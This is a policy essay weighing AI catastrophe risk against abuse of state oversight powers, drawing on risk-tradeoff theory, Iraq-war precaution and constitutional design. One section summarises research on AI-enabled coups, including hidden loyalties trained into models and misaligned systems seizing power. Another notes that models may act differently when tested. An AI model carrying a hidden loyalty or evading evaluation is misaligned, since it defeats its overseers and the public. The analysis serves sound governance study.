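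A **risk substitution** exposes the same people to a different harm. Chlorine in drinking water may cause some cancers, but it also kills microbes, so a town that uses less of it may have fewer cancers but more infectious disease. The book's chapter on water concluded that the added disease would probably outweigh the cancers avoided. The conflict between AI catastrophe and entrenched abuse is mostly a risk substitution, because a power to block releases may protect citizens from a dangerous model while leaving them more exposed to abuse by their own government.

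In a **risk transfer**, a remedy shifts the original kind of harm to other people. Recycling lead batteries keeps lead out of dumps, but the smelters that recover the lead release some into the air that workers and neighbors breathe. A country could transfer AI risk by barring a hazardous model from its own market while letting the developer test it abroad. This would protect the country only from local harms, since an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable model would not stay abroad.

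A **risk transformation** changes both the harm and the people who bear it. Fuel economy standards are supposed to reduce pollution, but Graham argued that they also led manufacturers to build smaller cars, in which more people die in crashes. This example doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because many of the people who breathe the pollution also drive. With AI, officials who inspect unreleased models to protect the public might learn new hacking techniques, which their government's intelligence service could use against journalists in another country.

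These distinctions affect how hard a decision is. With an offset, an analyst can subtract one number of cancers, or thefts, from another. With a substitution, the analyst must judge how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid another, and data on AI models cannot settle that. Transfers and transformations also raise a question of fairness, because the people who bear the new risk gain little from the measure and may have no vote in the country that adopts it.

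Graham and Wiener gave several reasons why regulators overlook countervailing risks. The people who would suffer are often absent when officials make the decision. Officials give too much weight to recent and visible dangers. And legislatures create agencies with narrow missions, so a side effect may be another agency's responsibility or no agency's. This last problem seems likely with AI, because an office that tests models will hire people who understand models, and few of them will know much about how courts lose their independence.

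Their institutional remedy fits AI poorly. They rejected an all-powerful "physician king" but cautiously supported some central review within the federal government. Esty thought this too timid and preferred Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small White House group of experts with authority across agencies. Such a group could notice that a rule on water affects cancer, but it would be badly placed to judge whether the White House might abuse a power over AI. The review of counterterrorism measures that Stern and Wiener (2006) proposed in *Precaution Against Terrorism* has the same problem.

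### The benefits that analysts leave out

A measure can also reduce dangers that nobody adopted it to address. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that analysts who looked for side effects looked only for bad ones. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars reduced air pollution as intended, and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide by exhaust gas. An analyst who counts a rule's harmful side effects but not its beneficial ones will reject some rules that save lives.

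Courts had begun to make the mistake of considering a rule's unplanned harms but not its unplanned benefits. When the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, opponents argued that ozone also blocks ultraviolet light, so reducing it might cause more cataracts and skin cancer. Judge Stephen Williams of the federal appeals court in Washington found it "bizarre" that the agency would study only half of a pollutant's health effects, and the court ordered it to consider ozone's possible health benefits too. The agency later judged the added harm negligible compared with the rule's benefits. Rascoff and Revesz agreed that the agency should look for such harms, but noted that Williams never mentioned a matching duty to look for unplanned benefits. They traced the imbalance to the origins of risk tradeoff analysis in the deregulatory politics of the Reagan years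 and the mid-1990s.

Graham and Wiener had mentioned side-benefits but expected them to be rarer than side-harms. In their account, a well-organized group persuades a regulator to shift a risk from the group to other people, whom the regulator ignores because they have no say in the decision. No similar pressure produces accidental benefits, and an official who noticed one would either reduce it or demand political support in return.

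Rascoff and Revesz found several gaps in this reasoning. It covers only transfers and transformations, since a group gains nothing by lobbying to exchange one risk to itself for another. Regulators also usually hear from several competing groups rather than one. A group that wants a rule has good reason to advertise the rule's side benefits, because the people who would gain are possible allies. And officials often cannot trim a side benefit even if they want to. For example, a limit on sulfur dioxide may also reduce greenhouse gases, and officials cannot keep the first effect without the second.

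Later evidence shows that analysts cannot safely ignore side-benefits. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, examined every major rule that the Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2019. In nearly half of the cases, side-benefits determined whether the rule's measured benefits exceeded its costs. Most of these side-benefits came from reductions in fine particles, so the finding is weak evidence of how common side-benefits are outside air pollution.

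Wiener replied in 2020 that a full analysis counts both countervailing harms and co-benefits, and that the 1995 book had said so. That principle is right and leaves the two sides little to disagree about, but it does not support the prediction that co-benefits would be rare. An analysis of AI oversight should list all the harms and benefits before judging any of them, including what would happen to political liberty if the government had no such powers.

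### Tyranny without oversight powers

Tyranny remains a danger even if a legislature refuses to create oversight powers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could itself help a few people seize a state. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and they could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a coup leader no longer needs their consent.

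The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company might replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that person. Someone with enough access to a model's training might give the model a hidden loyalty, which would persist as the army and the ministries adopted it. Or a small group might have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. None of these requires a licensing law. The leader of an AI company could attempt the second or third, and a president could attempt the first by buying AI for the armed forces.

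Nobody has carried out a coup in this way, so the argument rests on what earlier coups needed and on what AI might soon do. That evidence is too thin to support a precise probability. But the argument only requires that some powerful people want more power, as many have throughout history, and not that AI systems develop aims of their own. The case against licensing also depends on ambitious officials misusing a new tool, so anyone who accepts it will find it hard to dismiss this argument as far-fetched.

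Oversight powers could make such a seizure less likely. An evaluator checking whether a model might escape its developer's control could discover that the model secretly favors the developer's chief executive. Congress could learn from incident reports that a company is using a far stronger system internally than the one it sells. An analysis that lists only the ways officials might abuse their powers omits these side benefits of a measure against AI catastrophe.

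The same powers could make it easier for the officials who hold them to seize control. A government that favors one developer gives it, and perhaps itself, the exclusive access that the paper warns about. Evaluators inside companies would also know where the most capable systems are and how their owners guard them. So oversight can raise or lower the risk of tyranny, and only the net change counts for or against it.

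### The arithmetic of two linked risks

Wiener thought that the worst global risks make the strongest case for acting early, because a society can't learn from a disaster that destroys it. He added that analysts must still weigh any catastrophe that the precaution might cause. A simple formula shows what this involves. Let *a* be the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period and *t* the chance of entrenched abuse over the same period. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is

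(1 − *a*)(1 − *t*).

These probabilities are only illustrative. Suppose that without oversight powers, *a* is 0.10 and *t* is 0.03. Part of *t* comes from the risk of AI-enabled coups. The chance of escaping both catastrophes is then 0.90 × 0.97, or 0.873. Now suppose that a power to block releases cuts *a* to 0.06. The power also lowers *t* by one percentage point by exposing private plots, but raises it by three because officials could abuse it, so *t* becomes 0.05. The chance of escaping both rises to 0.94 × 0.95, or 0.893, so the power is worth having.

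If official abuse adds six points instead of three, *t* is 0.08 and the chance of escape falls to 0.865, slightly worse than with no power. The decision reverses when *t* passes about 0.071, and that threshold affects how much evidence each side should have to produce. People who agree completely about what AI models can do could therefore reach opposite decisions because their estimates of the risk of official abuse differ by three percentage points.

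Incomplete counting can also reverse the conclusion about whether the power helps. A civil libertarian who accepts the more favorable figures but assumes no danger of tyranny without the power will compare a chance of escape of 0.893 with it to 0.90 without it, and reject a measure that in fact helps. An AI specialist who counts the private plots that oversight would expose, but not the abuse it would add, will put *t* at 0.02 and the chance of escape at 0.921. The power will then look valuable even if *t* is really 0.08, in which case it does harm.

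Independence is assumed for convenience and is unlikely to hold. In general, the chance of escaping both catastrophes is 1 − *a* − *t* + *b*, where *b* is the chance that both happen. The table compares independence with two extremes. In one, the catastrophes never occur together, as when extinction leaves nobody to oppress. In the other, *b* is as high as it can be given *a* and *t*.

| Illustrative case | Independent | Never both | Greatest overlap |
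|---|---|---|---|
| No power (*a* = 0.10, *t* = 0.03) | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| Power, less abuse (*a* = 0.06, *t* = 0.05) | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.940 |
| Power, more abuse (*a* = 0.06, *t* = 0.08) | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.920 |

The first two columns give the same verdicts because, with probabilities this small, the chance of both catastrophes is tiny. But in the last column, the power helps even when *t* is 0.08. With the greatest possible overlap, the less likely catastrophe happens only when the more likely one does, so only the larger of the two probabilities matters. The power lowers that larger probability from 0.10 to 0.08.

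Some overlap is plausible, since both dangers grow with AI's capabilities, but a shared cause has to be very strong to change the result. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stalls and neither catastrophe can happen, and that otherwise both dangers are twice as large as in the table. The three chances of escape are then 0.876, 0.896 and 0.870, and the conclusions are the same as when the dangers are independent.

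One catastrophe might also bring about the other. A disaster that a country survives could frighten it into granting emergency powers that it never takes back. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those of their users, to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. If so, preventing coups also helps prevent loss of control. The formula already counts a coup that ends this way as a failure, so this possibility does not further reduce the chance of escaping catastrophe, but it does make the average coup worse.

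The formula treats every failure as equally bad, which few people would accept. A legislator can instead compare changes in expected loss, multiplying each change in probability by how bad the outcome would be. In the illustration, the power lowers *a* by 0.04 and raises *t* by either 0.02 or 0.05. If entrenched abuse is half as bad as an AI catastrophe, the power wins in both cases, since 0.04 is more than half of 0.05. If abuse is three times as bad, the power loses in both, since 0.04 is less than three times 0.02. The exact estimate of *t* decides the matter only when the legislator regards the two outcomes as roughly equal. (These sums ignore the small chance of both happening.)

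What each word covers therefore matters a great deal. Someone who uses "AI catastrophe" to mean human extinction will probably support the power across a wide range of probability estimates. Someone who expects society to recover from most AI catastrophes, which they see as terrible accidents, but expects an AI-equipped tyranny to last could reasonably oppose the power with the same probabilities.

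### When money is the link

Two catastrophes can also be linked because society has to pay for protection against both. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that averting both may be a mistake even if averting either one alone would be worth the price.

Their simplest example has two periods. Two catastrophes are certain to strike in the second period unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption starts at 1. Before the cost of averting them is subtracted, consumption in the second period is 1 if society averts both, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. Averting a catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption in both periods. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so it is always negative, and numbers closer to zero are better. This formula also means that a given loss of consumption reduces welfare more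 when people are poorer.

- If society averts neither, consumption is 1 and then 0.25, and total welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5.
- If it averts one, consumption is 0.65 and then 0.325, and total welfare is about −4.62.
- If it averts both, consumption is 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.4225, in both periods, and total welfare is about −4.73.

It is therefore best to avert only one catastrophe, although each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. Society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe if the other were still to come, and doing so costs only 35 percent. But after paying for the first project, society is poorer and would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption for the second, slightly less than the 35 percent it costs. Martin and Pindyck summed up the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply," with both measured in terms of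 welfare.

This conflict disappears if protection becomes cheap enough. At a price of 30 percent instead of 35, averting both catastrophes gives welfare of −4.08 and averting one gives −4.29, so society should avert both. A lower price does not help when averting one catastrophe makes the other more likely. A power to block AI releases could cost the taxpayer nothing and still not be worth having, because it makes entrenched abuse more likely. Martin and Pindyck allowed for policies that help against two catastrophes, such as a measure against nuclear terrorism that also prevents biological attacks, but they did not work out the case in which a policy against one makes the other more likely.

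Their title refers to Scylla and Charybdis, the monster and the whirlpool between which Odysseus had to sail. His problem was closer to the one with AI than to the one in their model, because steering away from the whirlpool took his ship within reach of the monster, and money could not have changed that. A working-paper version of the article, published in 2014, gives "inspection and surveillance programs" as an example of measures against nuclear terrorism. Such programs cost money, as the model assumes, but they can also create dangers of their own.

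The two kinds of link also differ in how one danger affects the value of removing the other. In the two-period example, society would pay 33 percent of consumption to avert a single catastrophe, but 40 percent if a second was also coming, because the second would leave people poor and make every remaining loss more painful. When the catastrophes would end everything people value, a second danger instead reduces the value of averting the first. Cutting *a* by one percentage point raises the chance of escaping both by (1 − *t*) points, so if *t* were 0.5, half of the benefit would be lost. Someone who thinks tyranny is very likely whatever happens therefore has less reason to pay for protection against AI catastrophe, unless the same measure also makes tyranny less likely.

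Martin and Pindyck also found that dealing with the worst problem first can lead to a poor choice. In one example with three catastrophes, the best single project is to avert the first, and averting all three is better still, but the best plan is to avert only the second and third. Society therefore has to compare combinations of projects, and the best combination can depend on values that data do not settle. They applied the method to seven real dangers, using figures they called rough, and found that whether to avert a climate catastrophe depended on how strongly they assumed society dislikes risk.

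### Reducing both risks at once

Graham and Wiener thought that regulators could sometimes avoid a trade-off between risks. They drew a curve, the risk protection frontier, showing the best combinations of protection against a target risk and a countervailing risk that a society can achieve with its present methods. Moving along the curve increases protection against one risk but reduces it against the other. A better method shifts the curve outward, so that society can have more protection against both. They called this a risk-superior move.

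Airbags illustrate both kinds of change. Weakening or disconnecting the bags would have saved some children but led to the deaths of some adults, which is a move along the curve. Putting children in the back seat and designing bags that adjust to the person in front of them protected both groups. In slides presented at the National Academies, Wiener gives simpler examples, such as doctors washing their hands, which makes hospitals safer without withholding any treatment.

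In the illustration above, a power that cut *a* to 0.06 and left *t* at 0.03 would raise the chance of escaping both to 0.912, well above the chance in either of the other versions. Several measures might have this effect for AI, though each has a weakness.

Testing models for hidden loyalties is perhaps the best candidate, because the same tests can uncover aims of its own that a model hides from its developer. This reduces the danger of both a coup and loss of control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended such audits. But the tests would have to cover the systems the government uses, and someone outside the government would have to run them. Otherwise officials could overlook a loyalty that benefits them.

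Better security for model weights also reduces both kinds of risk, because terrorists and people plotting a coup could both use a stolen model. But if the government provides the security, it may gain access to the models. And if secrecy means that only a handful of people know what a company's best system can do, fewer people could notice someone misusing it. Strict rules on who can copy a model, combined with wide knowledge of what it can do, would avoid some of these problems.

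Independent testers, as in the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, could lower *a* while giving officials less direct control over developers. METR's work on the July break-in shows that an outside evaluator can learn much about dangerous behavior without a government-run investigation. The weak point is who decides which testers qualify. An official who can disqualify a tester can punish it for unwelcome findings, and a company that chooses and pays its own tester can pick a lenient one.

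Sending the results to several recipients, such as the regulator and congressional leaders of both parties, would make it harder for one official to hide or exploit them. But detailed results may explain how to misuse a model, and every additional recipient could leak them. Unless the reports leave out such details, the measure trades a little protection against misuse for more protection against abuse by officials.

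Whether a measure reduces both the risk from AI and the risk from oversight powers also depends on what it is compared with. A licensing statute with listed grounds for refusal and appeals to a court could reduce both risks compared with the administration's informal approvals, because it would limit officials' discretion and give the regulator the staff and authority to catch more of the dangerous models. But it would have to replace the informal pressure. If officials kept applying it, a company that won in court could still lose a government contract.

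Safeguards of this kind can do little alone but a great deal when combined with a power. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a power alone gives *a* = 0.06 and *t* = 0.08, so the chance of escape is 0.865, and that safeguards would halve *t* to 0.04. Legislators who vote on the power first will reject it, because it would lower the chance of escape from the current 0.873. If they vote on the safeguards first, they may see little point in restraining a power that does not exist. Adopting both would raise the chance to 0.902. The order in which measures take effect matters for the same reason. The draft SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect 18 months before most of its other measures, and during that time the country would be closer to 0.865 than to 0.902.

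## Precaution by the state and precaution against the state

Fears of unchecked danger and of unchecked government both have long histories outside AI. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government argued that it had to act against possible enemies before it had proof of their plans. In the 1780s, opponents of the proposed US Constitution argued that the people should deny the new government dangerous powers without waiting for proof that it would abuse them.

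### The war on terrorism as precaution

Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 amounted to a precautionary principle for terrorism. During the Cold War the United States had relied largely on deterrence, but threats of retaliation mean little to suicide attackers with no territory to defend. Under the new strategy, the United States would act against threats before they had fully formed, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack."

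President Bush said in June 2002 that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." The European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, made a similar point that year when she remarked that people who smell smoke don't wait for the house to burn down before they tackle the cause.

The strategy went well beyond what international law had traditionally allowed. Lawyers distinguish preemptive war, which a country starts because an enemy is about to attack, from preventive war, which it starts against a threat that may never arrive. Only preemptive war had a recognized legal basis, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive. At home, the government detained suspects indefinitely without charge, and Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks.

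Olivier Godard objected to the comparison, arguing that the Iraq war does not fit the more careful versions of the precautionary principle, such as the European Commission's of 2000, which require scientific assessment and a comparison of costs and benefits. Stern and Wiener answered that they meant the more aggressive versions. The war is therefore evidence about what a strong precautionary principle can lead to, but it is much weaker evidence against the mild version in the Rio Declaration.

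The political left and right had also swapped their usual positions on precaution. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, wanted new facts and a threat assessment before any attack on Iraq, although Greens usually object when industry asks for the same before a rule on food or chemicals. Bush had cited incomplete scientific knowledge as a reason to reject the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. His chief regulatory official, John Graham, who co-wrote *Risk vs. Risk*, called the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn." Stern and Wiener concluded that both sides should judge each precaution by its consequences. Their comparison also suggests that most people's support for precaution depends on which danger they fear and which institutions they trust.

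### The burden of proof over Iraq

A country that strikes first in self-defense has traditionally had to show that its enemy was about to attack. During the 1990s, the United States and the United Nations likewise had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before imposing further sanctions. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments reversed this and told Saddam Hussein to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. When Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case for war at the UN in February 2003, Canada's foreign minister said the speech transferred the burden of proof to Hussein.

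Hussein could hardly have met that burden. As Stern and Wiener point out, disclosing some weapons would have raised suspicion that Iraq was hiding more, and denying having any would have looked like stonewalling. When UN inspectors returned in 2002 and found nothing, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, later complained that the Bush administration had treated "unaccounted for" weapons as if they existed. After the invasion, the US government's own search team concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its capacity soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

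An AI developer could find itself in a similar position. A regulator can treat any dangerous capability the developer's tests find as confirming its suspicion, and if they find none, it can reply that the model may have concealed one. Both responses may be reasonable, since some models do behave differently when they recognize a test, but together they let a hostile official count any result against the developer. Stern and Wiener accept that shifting the burden of proof can be a sensible way to get information from whoever has it. To prevent abuse, the regulator would have to say in advance which results would satisfy it.

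The intelligence agencies had reasons to overstate the threat. They had underestimated weapons programs many times before, including Iraq's in 1991, and they had just failed to prevent the September 11 attacks. Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence described a familiar pattern in which memories of one failure lead analysts to overestimate the next threat. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, thought that personal incentives also mattered. In his view, analysts who predict disaster are treated as heroes if it happens and escape criticism if it doesn't, because everyone is relieved.

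Officials who test AI models have much the same incentives, especially after an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face. The public will blame them if they approve a model that does serious harm, but hardly anyone outside the company will know if they block a safe one. These incentives can lead even honest officials to refuse too many models.

### The one percent doctrine

Vice President Dick Cheney took the precautionary argument to its extreme. He held that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda develop a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" in deciding how to respond. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule quotes him in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* (2013), a chapter of *The Constitution of Risk*, citing an account by the journalist Ron Suskind.

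An example from Stern and Wiener shows how far Cheney's rule departs from ordinary risk analysis. If an attack that would kill 500,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is 5,000 lives a year. That is enough to justify costly precautions, and Stern and Wiener would give it extra weight because people find one mass disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths. Cheney's rule treats the attack as certain and counts all 500,000 deaths. Under that rule, a response that killed 20,000 people in the same year (an invented figure) would seem justified, although it would kill four times the expected number of deaths from the attack.

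The doctrine also gives no guidance when the response has its own 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, because the government must then treat that catastrophe as certain too. The two legislators in the earlier example disagreed about whether AI or the state was more dangerous, but each put both dangers at 1 percent or more, so Cheney's rule would require each of them to treat both as certain.

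### The risks that the governments neglected

Stern and Wiener thought that the decision to invade Iraq should have depended on all the war's likely consequences, whereas public debate centered on whether the weapons existed. In their view, even a small chance that Iraq had them might have justified a cheap and safe invasion, but certainty would not have justified one that did more harm than good. They found no sign that either government had systematically studied the likely consequences beforehand.

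They identified several countervailing risks:

- **Civilian deaths.** By mid-2005 one group of researchers had counted roughly 24,000, while a survey of Iraqi households put the number at about 100,000 by October 2004.
- **More terrorism.** The occupation of a Muslim country could help al-Qaeda to recruit.
- **Less capacity for other threats.** With its forces tied down in Iraq, the United States was less able to deal with Iran and North Korea.
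- **Lost credibility.** Other countries might not believe the next warning, even if it was true.
- **The spread of weapons.** Thieves took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed.

The danger of weapons spreading would have been greater if the governments had been right that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, because terrorists could have bought or stolen them in the chaos of an invasion. Similarly, if a government seized a dangerous AI model in a hurry, people with access might copy the weights before officials secured them.

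To prevent such mistakes, Stern and Wiener wanted experts to review security measures before the government adopted them, much as a White House office already reviews environmental rules. The reviewers would be independent of the agencies proposing the measures. Stern and Wiener replied to the objection that this would take too long by arguing that the American and British governments had spent months preparing for war, and that analysts can work through likely scenarios in advance. They did not want the results to bind the president, since an enemy who knew the president had to follow them could exploit that.

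Such a review would help only if the analysts thought of the right risks. In March 2003, the economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel compared the costs and benefits of the Iraq war and concluded that it was worthwhile. They forecast about 35,000 deaths over 30 years, but a later study estimated that nearly that many people had died in the first two to three years. They also left out the possibility that the war would increase terrorism.

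The proposal offers even less protection against abuse of power. Stern and Wiener would have allowed the government to keep reviews secret and would not have let courts enforce them. They suggested several places to put the reviewers, including the office of the Director of National Intelligence. That official now leads the White House task force on AI, so if the reviewers were placed there, the same person could both exercise and review the government's power over AI.

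### Constitutions as precautions

Constitution writers have often reasoned as Cheney did, but with the government as the suspected danger. Vermeule calls this approach precautionary constitutionalism. It addresses political risks, such as dictatorship, corruption and the oppression of minorities, which arise from how a society designs its institutions and assigns power to them.

His most extreme example comes from the Antifederalists, who opposed ratifying the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788. One of them, writing as Brutus, proposed as an axiom that the people should never authorize their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. The axiom applies however unlikely the injury is. Brutus, arguing against state power, and Cheney, arguing for it, therefore both treated a possible harm as if it were certain.

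Applied literally, the axiom would rule out nearly all oversight powers and much else. Justice James Iredell pointed out in 1798 that a legislature with the power to tax might take nineteen of the twenty shillings in every pound, but few people would conclude that it should have no power to tax.

The philosopher David Hume offered a more defensible rule. In designing a government, he wrote, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only in his own interest. On Vermeule's reading, Hume did not believe that all officials are knaves, only that a constitution works better if its designers assume so. One reason is that a bad official may do more harm than a good one does good. Suppose nine honest officials each do one unit of good and a tenth, dishonest one does 20 units of harm. Together, the ten do more harm than good. Rules that restrain the knave are worthwhile as long as they let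 the others do most of their good.

Hume's rule suits AI oversight better than Brutus's axiom does, because it allows a power that has strong controls. A legislature applying the rule would imagine the president after next, rather than the present regulator, deciding which models may be released. Even strong controls might not hold against a determined knave.

Precautionary reasoning about government can point in opposite directions, as it does with AI. At the U.S. Constitutional Convention, Edmund Randolph opposed giving executive power to one person because he saw in it "the foetus of monarchy," while James Wilson thought it would be the best safeguard against tyranny. A legislature that wants to prevent abuse by an AI regulator faces the same choice. The public can more easily hold one director responsible, but a president may find a commission harder to capture.

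People switched sides in this debate too. In his biography of George Washington, Chief Justice John Marshall mocked the Antifederalists for thinking that a power's potential for abuse was a conclusive argument against granting it. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), he used that argument himself to stop states from taxing a federal bank, writing that "the power to tax involves the power to destroy."

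### Futility

*Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the next chapter of Vermeule's book, collects four kinds of argument against such precautions. One, which Alexander Hamilton made in *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting the Constitution, is that they will not work. The Antifederalists wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime because a ruler could use one to seize power. Hamilton replied that Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both needed to raise troops against uprisings. He argued that the government would stretch any emergency exceptions to a ban and would break a ban that had none.

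A law forbidding the government to halt AI development could fail in the same two ways. After a serious attack involving AI, officials would either find an exception or ignore the law, and most of the public would probably support them. The White House's informal gatekeeping suggests that withholding legal powers does not reliably stop a government from intervening.

The futility argument counts equally against safeguards on oversight powers. Several scholars want courts to require clear authorization from Congress before upholding a president's emergency measures. Vermeule doubts this would restrain anyone, because judges in a crisis fear the consequences of ruling against the government and can usually find some statute that seems to authorize its actions. If he is right, a provision letting courts overturn orders to halt AI development would be weakest when a president was most likely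 to misuse such orders.

The legal scholar Jonathan Turley, who reviewed the book in *A Fox in the Hedges* (2015), replied that a rule is not futile just because officials fail to obey it. Presidents sometimes commit impeachable offenses, and nobody concludes that the rules against them are pointless. He added that any other way of limiting presidents in a crisis would depend on the same unreliable judges. Both replies are sound. A rule that officials sometimes break can still deter them at other times and help the public recognize when something is wrong.

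Madison's remedy was to give someone a reason to enforce the rule, so that ambition would "counteract ambition." With AI, the enforcer might be a company that loses money when officials block its model, or a congressional committee led by the opposing party. The company is less dependable than the committee if it will soon need another approval from those officials.

### Jeopardy

A precaution may work and still do too much harm in other ways. Hamilton warned that a country without a peacetime army would have to wait for an invasion before preparing for it. Such a country, he argued, would expose its property and liberty to foreign enemies because it feared rulers its own citizens had chosen. Madison argued more generally in *Federalist* 41 that any power to do good involves discretion, which officials can abuse, so the choice is always among imperfect arrangements.

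Vermeule concludes that the best achievable amount of abuse is greater than zero, because a country could eliminate abuse only by giving up powers that do far more good than harm. For AI, this means a legislature should not reject a power to block dangerous models merely because some official will someday use it to punish a company that criticized the president.

That argument is convincing for abuses that a country can correct. On that view, a country tolerates a small, steady amount of misconduct for the sake of useful government, as a shop tolerates some theft. The comparison fails for entrenched abuse of power, because the harm from a single case could outweigh all the good that the power ever did. A legislature can accept that a few licenses will be unfairly refused and still insist on keeping the chance of entrenchment extremely small.

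### Perversity

Some precautions may bring about what they are meant to prevent. In *Federalist* 8, Hamilton argued that if fear of a national army led Americans to reject the Constitution, the states would become rivals and each would keep a standing army against the others. Constant military danger would then push their governments toward monarchy. At the convention he made the point more briefly, saying that Rome's government had been so weak that it was "obliged to create dictators."

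Applied to AI, the argument is that a government without legal powers over AI will improvise them after a disaster. A frightened legislature would probably pass a broader law, with fewer safeguards, than it would if it acted calmly now. After the September 11 attacks, for example, measures that few would have considered in August 2001 were in force by the end of the year. Someone who fears state power above all might therefore support a limited licensing law today.

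Evidence that weak governments lead to dictatorship is less clear. Some political scientists have argued that the separation of powers between presidents and legislatures in Latin America produced deadlock, and that frustrated citizens then accepted a strongman. Vermeule acknowledges that others dispute this, because already unstable countries may be more likely to choose presidential systems.

He also applies the argument to Hume's rule. Rules that treat every official as a knave may drive away honest people who resent the suspicion and leave the jobs to dishonest ones. This could harm an AI regulator more than most agencies, because the experts it needs can earn more elsewhere and many would take the job mainly out of public spirit.

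Turley is most skeptical of perversity arguments. Vermeule took the terms futility, jeopardy and perversity from the economist Albert Hirschman, who had used them to describe standard rhetoric against reform. Turley thinks the arguments have the same weakness here, because they give a possible outcome as much weight as a likely one. For example, Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1949 that protecting a demagogue's speech could eventually destroy free speech, but Turley replies that authoritarian rule has historically begun with governments denying free speech. The distinction between possible and likely outcomes is also useful for AI. A disaster would probably lead to hasty legislation, but whether a licensing law would make tyranny less likely overall depends on how well the law's limits work.

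### Ackerman's escalator

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman fears a presidential or military coup in the United States and thinks courts step in too late to prevent one. He has proposed what he calls a supermajoritarian escalator, under which a president's emergency powers would lapse unless Congress renewed them by a larger majority each time. The first vote might require a simple majority, and later ones 60, 70 and 80 percent. A president would eventually need the support of many opponents, who have little reason to give it unless the emergency is real.

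Vermeule objects that the escalator creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when something protects you from the consequences. Legislators have less to fear from granting a power if they know it will soon be hard to renew, so they may grant such powers more often. At the extreme, the escalator could make emergency powers more common, even though it is intended to restrain them.

Whether that defeats the proposal depends on which harm matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the escalator Congress grants emergency powers over AI in two crises out of ten and leaves them in place for ten years each time. With the escalator, it grants them in six crises, but they lapse after a year. The country then spends six years under emergency powers instead of 20, which is a clear improvement if the harm builds up gradually. But a president who wants to seize control permanently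 may need only a few months, and the escalator triples the number of opportunities. In that case, the escalator would help only if the powers were too narrow to let the president stop the next vote.

### Remedies after the fact

Critics of precaution also argue that it is often unnecessary, because courts can deal with abuses as they occur. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who published a commentary on the Constitution in 1833, accepted that standing armies were dangerous but thought going without them could be too. The right course, he wrote, was "to check the undue exercise of the power, not to withhold it." A century after *McCulloch*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered Marshall similarly, writing that the power to tax is not the power to destroy "while this Court sits."

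An AI company could sue if officials rejected its model for political reasons, and the government would keep its power to block dangerous models. Vermeule notes a drawback for the company, which must prove that an abuse has already taken place. Proof would be hard to find if officials had merely delayed a decision and given no reason.

American law already relies on this approach for most regulators. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge the case itself, and left it to the accused to show unfairness in particular cases. So an AI regulator in the Commerce Department could probably set standards, test models against them and rule on violations without breaking any general constitutional principle. If Congress wants to separate those tasks, it will have to write the separation into the statute.

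Holmes's answer depends on the court still sitting. Remedies after the fact can work against a corrupt official or a vindictive agency, but not against a government that has packed the courts or ignores their orders. They also fail for the worst AI risks, since a right to sue the developer is worth little after a pandemic that its model helped to create. Anyone who thinks lawsuits are not enough to deal with AI catastrophe should therefore think the same about entrenched abuse by the state.

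### The mature position

Vermeule concludes that people who design constitutions should weigh all political risks evenly, including those that their own precautions create. He calls this the mature position, another term from Hirschman, and he calls the general approach optimizing constitutionalism. This approach applies Graham and Wiener's aim for health regulation, the largest overall reduction in risk, to political power. He finds it already in Madison and Story, who admitted the dangers of standing armies and asked how to limit them.

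This position can count a violation of rights as a bad outcome in itself, without requiring anyone to assign a monetary value to liberty. It also allows strict precautions in particular cases, provided that someone has considered their downsides. But it excludes the arguments of both Brutus and Cheney, because each considered only one danger.

One objection is that the officials who do the weighing are biased. They may give too little weight to things that are hard to measure, such as liberty, or be too optimistic about their own plans. On this view, a blunt precautionary rule may work better in practice than careful balancing, even if perfect judges would not need one.

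Vermeule replies that there are biases on all sides. Some officials panic about terrorism, but others suffer from what he calls "libertarian panic," in which vivid memories of past abuses lead them to oppose justified security measures. An optimistic official may underestimate the danger of acting as well as the danger of doing nothing. He accepts that a full study of these biases might support a precautionary rule in some field, but insists that listing the biases on only one side cannot justify such a rule.

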